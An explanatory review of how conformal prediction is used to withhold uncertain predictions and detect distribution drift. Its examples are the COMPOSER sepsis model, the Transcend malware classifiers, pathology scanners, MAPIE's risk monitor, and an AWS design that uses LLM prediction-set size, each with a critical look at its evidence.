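*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a conformal step that withholds predictions on unfamiliar patients. A neural network condenses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers. The conformal step compares this list with two reference sets from the training data, one of septic cases and one of non-septic cases. For each set, it computes an outlier p-value, which is the share of reference cases that look at least as unusual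 as the new patient.

If both p-values are 0.05 or lower, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. A patient with p-values of 0.02 and 0.30 still gets a score, because resembling one of the two sets is enough.

The researchers tested COMPOSER on archived records from intensive care units and emergency departments. For each type of unit, they used three cohorts: test patients from the hospital system that supplied the training data, later patients from the same system, and patients from a second system. The table gives the range across these cohorts.

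| Unit | Septic hours withheld | Non-septic hours withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 12.4–13.9% | 24.6–27.8% |
| Emergency department | 6.5–9.9% | 13.6–16.1% |

If the reference sets were random samples of past cases, no more than about 5% of either group would be indeterminate without a shift. Every cohort exceeded this, including the test patients, whom the researchers had randomly separated from the training patients. This is probably because the researchers selected reference cases by how complete the data were and how well the model predicted the outcome, so an ordinary patient with many missing measurements can look unusual. A hospital that wanted to monitor the share of predictions withheld would have to measure its normal level.

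In intensive care, 38% of sepsis alarms were correct for the original test patients and 24% in the second hospital system, partly because sepsis was rarer there. The share of non-septic hours withheld differed by at most 3.2 percentage points between the cohorts, so it gave little indication of this drop.

In the second hospital system's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced about 85% fewer false sepsis alarms than a simpler neural network. But COMPOSER also has a different architecture and gives less weight to old measurements than that network does, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding predictions.

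### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego on 7 December 2022. When a patient's risk score passed a threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

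They used a statistical model of the earlier months to predict what would have happened without COMPOSER, allowing for season, patient numbers, age, other illnesses and COVID-19. The predicted death rate was 11.4% and the actual rate was 9.5%, a difference of 1.9 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5). The share of patients who received the full recommended sepsis treatment was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

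These results are encouraging but uncertain. The actual death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated reduction depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not randomise patients and had no comparison group from the same months.

The study also tests the whole system, including the risk model, alerts, staff training and nurses' decisions to call a doctor. It did not include a version of COMPOSER without the conformal step, so it cannot show whether withholding predictions saved any lives.

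### How the hospital checked for drift

Shashikumar and colleagues suggested that weekly or monthly rates of indeterminate cases could trigger changes to the model, but did not test this. The drift checks that Boussina and colleagues describe use other measures. A dashboard compares the median of each input with limits from the training data, and staff measure the model's sensitivity and the share of correct alarms every two weeks. A retraining plan takes effect if performance falls below preset thresholds, which had not happened by the time of their report.

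The share of withheld predictions could supplement these checks. Suppose COMPOSER normally withholds 15% of predictions, and 5% of patients now come from an unfamiliar group for whom it withholds 90%. The overall share withheld would rise to almost 19%. If COMPOSER made one prediction for each of about 1,900 patients a week, roughly the volume of the two departments, the weekly share would be more than four standard errors above normal. The median of any single input would probably hardly change.

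But Boussina and colleagues do not report the share withheld in live use. Even if they did, that figure could reveal false alarms but not whether the indicator detects a serious deterioration, because the hospital had not needed to retrain the model.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later project at the same hospital system, in which a language model helps assess patients whose COMPOSER scores fall in an uncertain range. That range depends on how often alarms at a given score are correct, not on whether the patient's data are unusual. COMPOSER therefore handles borderline scores and unusual data with separate procedures, and a hospital could monitor how often each is used.

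### Rejecting malware predictions

Malware classifiers are a good test of drift detection because malware authors keep changing their programs to evade them. Analysts often learn that a classifier is outdated only after examining programs it missed. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad et al., 2017) proposed using conformal p-values to identify an ageing classifier before its performance starts to degrade.

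Transcend leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged but checks how well the new program fits the predicted class. If the program's p-value is below a threshold for that class, Transcend rejects the prediction and sets the program aside for further analysis. A rise in the share of rejections may indicate drift, and measuring it requires no labels once the thresholds are set.

In his thesis, *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, Jordaney (2019) reports a test of Transcend on a classifier trained on Android apps from one collection, Drebin, and applied to apps from another, Marvin. Transcend filtered out 2,386 malicious apps and 241 benign ones. Jordaney then simulated retraining the classifier with these apps and their correct labels, and describes such apps as important for improving an outdated model.

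The test cannot show that rejections rise before accuracy falls, because switching to another collection changes all the data at once. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) also argues that the switch made drift unusually easy to detect. On one measure of the difference between training and test malware, the switch scored 697, while natural changes in that paper's own data averaged 190.

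### Four years of Android apps

Barbero and colleagues tested an improved version, Transcendent, on 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained the classifier on apps from 2014 and used apps from the same year to choose thresholds that gave the best results on accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration apps. They then tested it on apps from the next 48 months in order.

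Their main measure, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware the classifier finds with the share of its malware warnings that are correct. The table gives averages over the 48 months for three ways of calibrating the p-values and for thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities.

| Basis for rejection | F1, all predictions | F1, accepted | F1, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-values, one calibration set | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
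| P-values, ten data splits combined | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 |
| P-values, majority vote of ten splits | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Probabilities, one calibration set | 0.405 | 0.388 | 0.426 |

The p-values were much better than the probabilities at identifying unreliable predictions. F1 for accepted predictions stayed above 0.8 for two years with the first two methods. Barbero and colleagues describe this as doubling the model's useful life.

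They also conclude from the F1 scores of 0 in the last column that every rejected prediction would have been wrong. This does not follow, because F1 ignores benign apps that the classifier correctly labels as benign. A score of 0 shows only that none of the rejected predictions correctly identified malware. Transcendent also rejected some benign apps, and the classifier may have been right about many of them.

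### Rejections and the loss of accuracy

The share of rejected apps started near the level used for calibration and rose slowly each year. Rejections averaged about 26 apps a day, or roughly 20% of the total. Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in less than a year. Analysts could see the overall share of rejections before they could have confirmed the loss of accuracy, but that share was slow to reflect how serious the loss was.

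One reason is that only about a tenth of the apps were malicious. If Transcendent rejected 15% of all apps at first, and later rejected 75% of the malicious ones but still 15% of the benign ones, the overall rejection rate would rise only to 21%. Barbero and colleagues found that the rejection rate for malware was related to the classifier's decline, while the rate for benign apps stayed fairly stable. But an operator needs labels to measure the two rates separately.

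In a second test, on Windows programs from 2017, the rejection rate responded faster. It rose in the same month that a large amount of unfamiliar malware appeared, and the accepted predictions contained no additional errors. Thresholds on the classifier's probabilities failed under the same change. Rejections can therefore signal a shift quickly when many programs change at the same time.

Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the model is degrading, and suggest using it to trigger retraining. They did not set an alarm threshold, count false alarms or retrain the model in response to an alarm.

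Analysts would also need to label some accepted apps, because the rejected apps are a selected group and their labels cannot be used to estimate how accurate the remaining predictions are. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. After labelling the 26 rejected apps, its analysts could label about 50 randomly chosen accepted ones.

The study also describes DroidEvolver, another malware detector, which updates itself by treating its own predictions as correct labels. In a 24-month test, these updates kept its performance stable and hid a growing problem until the last four months, when errors in the labels made it deteriorate. DroidEvolver identified drift in a similar way to Transcend, but it compared new apps with only a small store of earlier ones and rejected more correct predictions than it kept.

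### Changes of laboratory or scanner

In medicine, a distribution shift can have a known start date, such as the day a hospital replaces a scanner. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to prostate pathology, where a new laboratory or scanner can change the images even if the disease is the same.

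A rise in flagged cases is easier to interpret when the date of a change, such as a new scanner, is known. Suppose a system normally flags 15% of biopsies as unreliable, and it flags 15 of the first 50 from a new scanner. If the underlying flag rate had not changed, 15 or more flags would occur in only about one in 200 such samples. The hospital could then have pathologists check all 50 biopsies before relying on the system again. Their diagnoses would show whether the system was making more errors or only flagging more images.

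### Risk monitoring in MAPIE

MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, includes a module that implements Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking. MAPIE's guide *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring* shows how to use the module with a simple classifier. In the example, the upper bound on the original error rate is 8% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so the alarm threshold is 13%.

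The example uses artificial streams of 800 labelled cases, which arrive in batches of 25. The module raised no alarm on a stable stream and detected both an abrupt shift and a slow one, though the guide says slow drift typically takes longer to detect. These results confirm that the software works as intended on three streams, but they do not measure how often alarms would be false or late in practice.

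The example monitors classification errors and does not use prediction sets or their sizes. The module also needs some labels. For operators with few or no labels, the guide refers to the methods of Zhang et al. and Amoukou et al., which rely on model-generated labels or estimated errors.

### Amazon's design for financial language models

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends set size as a warning in *Monitoring LLM Uncertainty in Financial Services on AWS* (2026). It describes a system for tasks such as rating credit risk or sorting regulatory documents, where correct labels can take weeks or months to arrive. The system produces a LAC prediction set for each input. If the set contains one label, the system processes the case automatically; otherwise it sends the case to a person. It also records the average set size, which operators can use to trigger an alarm.

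AWS describes a rise in average set size as a symptom of drift. It recommends testing separately for changes in the inputs and recalibrating if the test confirms a shift. AWS gives no performance data from any live system.

Its demonstration uses exam questions with four possible answers in subjects such as marketing and econometrics. The researchers calibrated Llama 3 8B on 306 questions and tested it on three batches, adding 40 difficult questions to the last batch.

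| Batch | Average set size | Coverage | Accuracy of top answer | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.62 | 93.9% | 80.0% | 40.9% |
| Second | 1.70 | 93.0% | 77.4% | 40.0% |
| Third, with difficult questions | 2.28 | 92.2% | 62.1% | 58.6% |

Set size rose as accuracy fell, but the design of the test made this almost inevitable. AWS selected the difficult questions because the model had low confidence in its answers, and LAC set size depends on the same probabilities. The percentages are consistent with a last batch of 116 questions. If the 76 questions not selected for difficulty were like those in the earlier batches, the sets for the difficult questions contained about 3.5 of the four answers on average. Sets this large also explain why coverage held. In each batch, however, 6–8% of the sets with a single answer were wrong, and set size cannot reveal such errors. AWS did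 not test a shift that made these errors much more common.

Empty sets were also impossible because the threshold kept every answer with a probability of at least 0.15, and the most likely of four answers always has at least 0.25. A bank sorting documents into 20 categories could get empty sets, which would lower the average set size. The routing rule would still send those cases to a person, so the share of cases sent for review may be a better indicator than the average.

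The design also periodically reruns labelled examples to measure coverage and accuracy. A fixed set of examples cannot reveal a change in the bank's documents, so the bank would have to keep adding newly labelled ones.

### What live records would need to include

No hospital, bank or regulator appears to have published how often a live conformal drift monitor raised false alarms. The published false-alarm rates for COMPOSER are for warnings that a patient has sepsis, not warnings that the model has deteriorated. AWS cites US, EU and UK rules as reasons to monitor models, but as AWS describes them, the rules call for monitoring and human oversight without prescribing set size or coverage.

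Even a low false-alarm rate matters when an organization monitors many models. A bank that monitors 100 models, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, would have to investigate about one false alarm a day.

A useful record would include each week's average set size or the share of predictions withheld, along with accuracy and coverage on a random sample of cases labelled later. It would also list every alarm, including false ones, and how staff responded. The San Diego hospitals may already have much of this for COMPOSER, since they run it every hour and measure its performance every two weeks.
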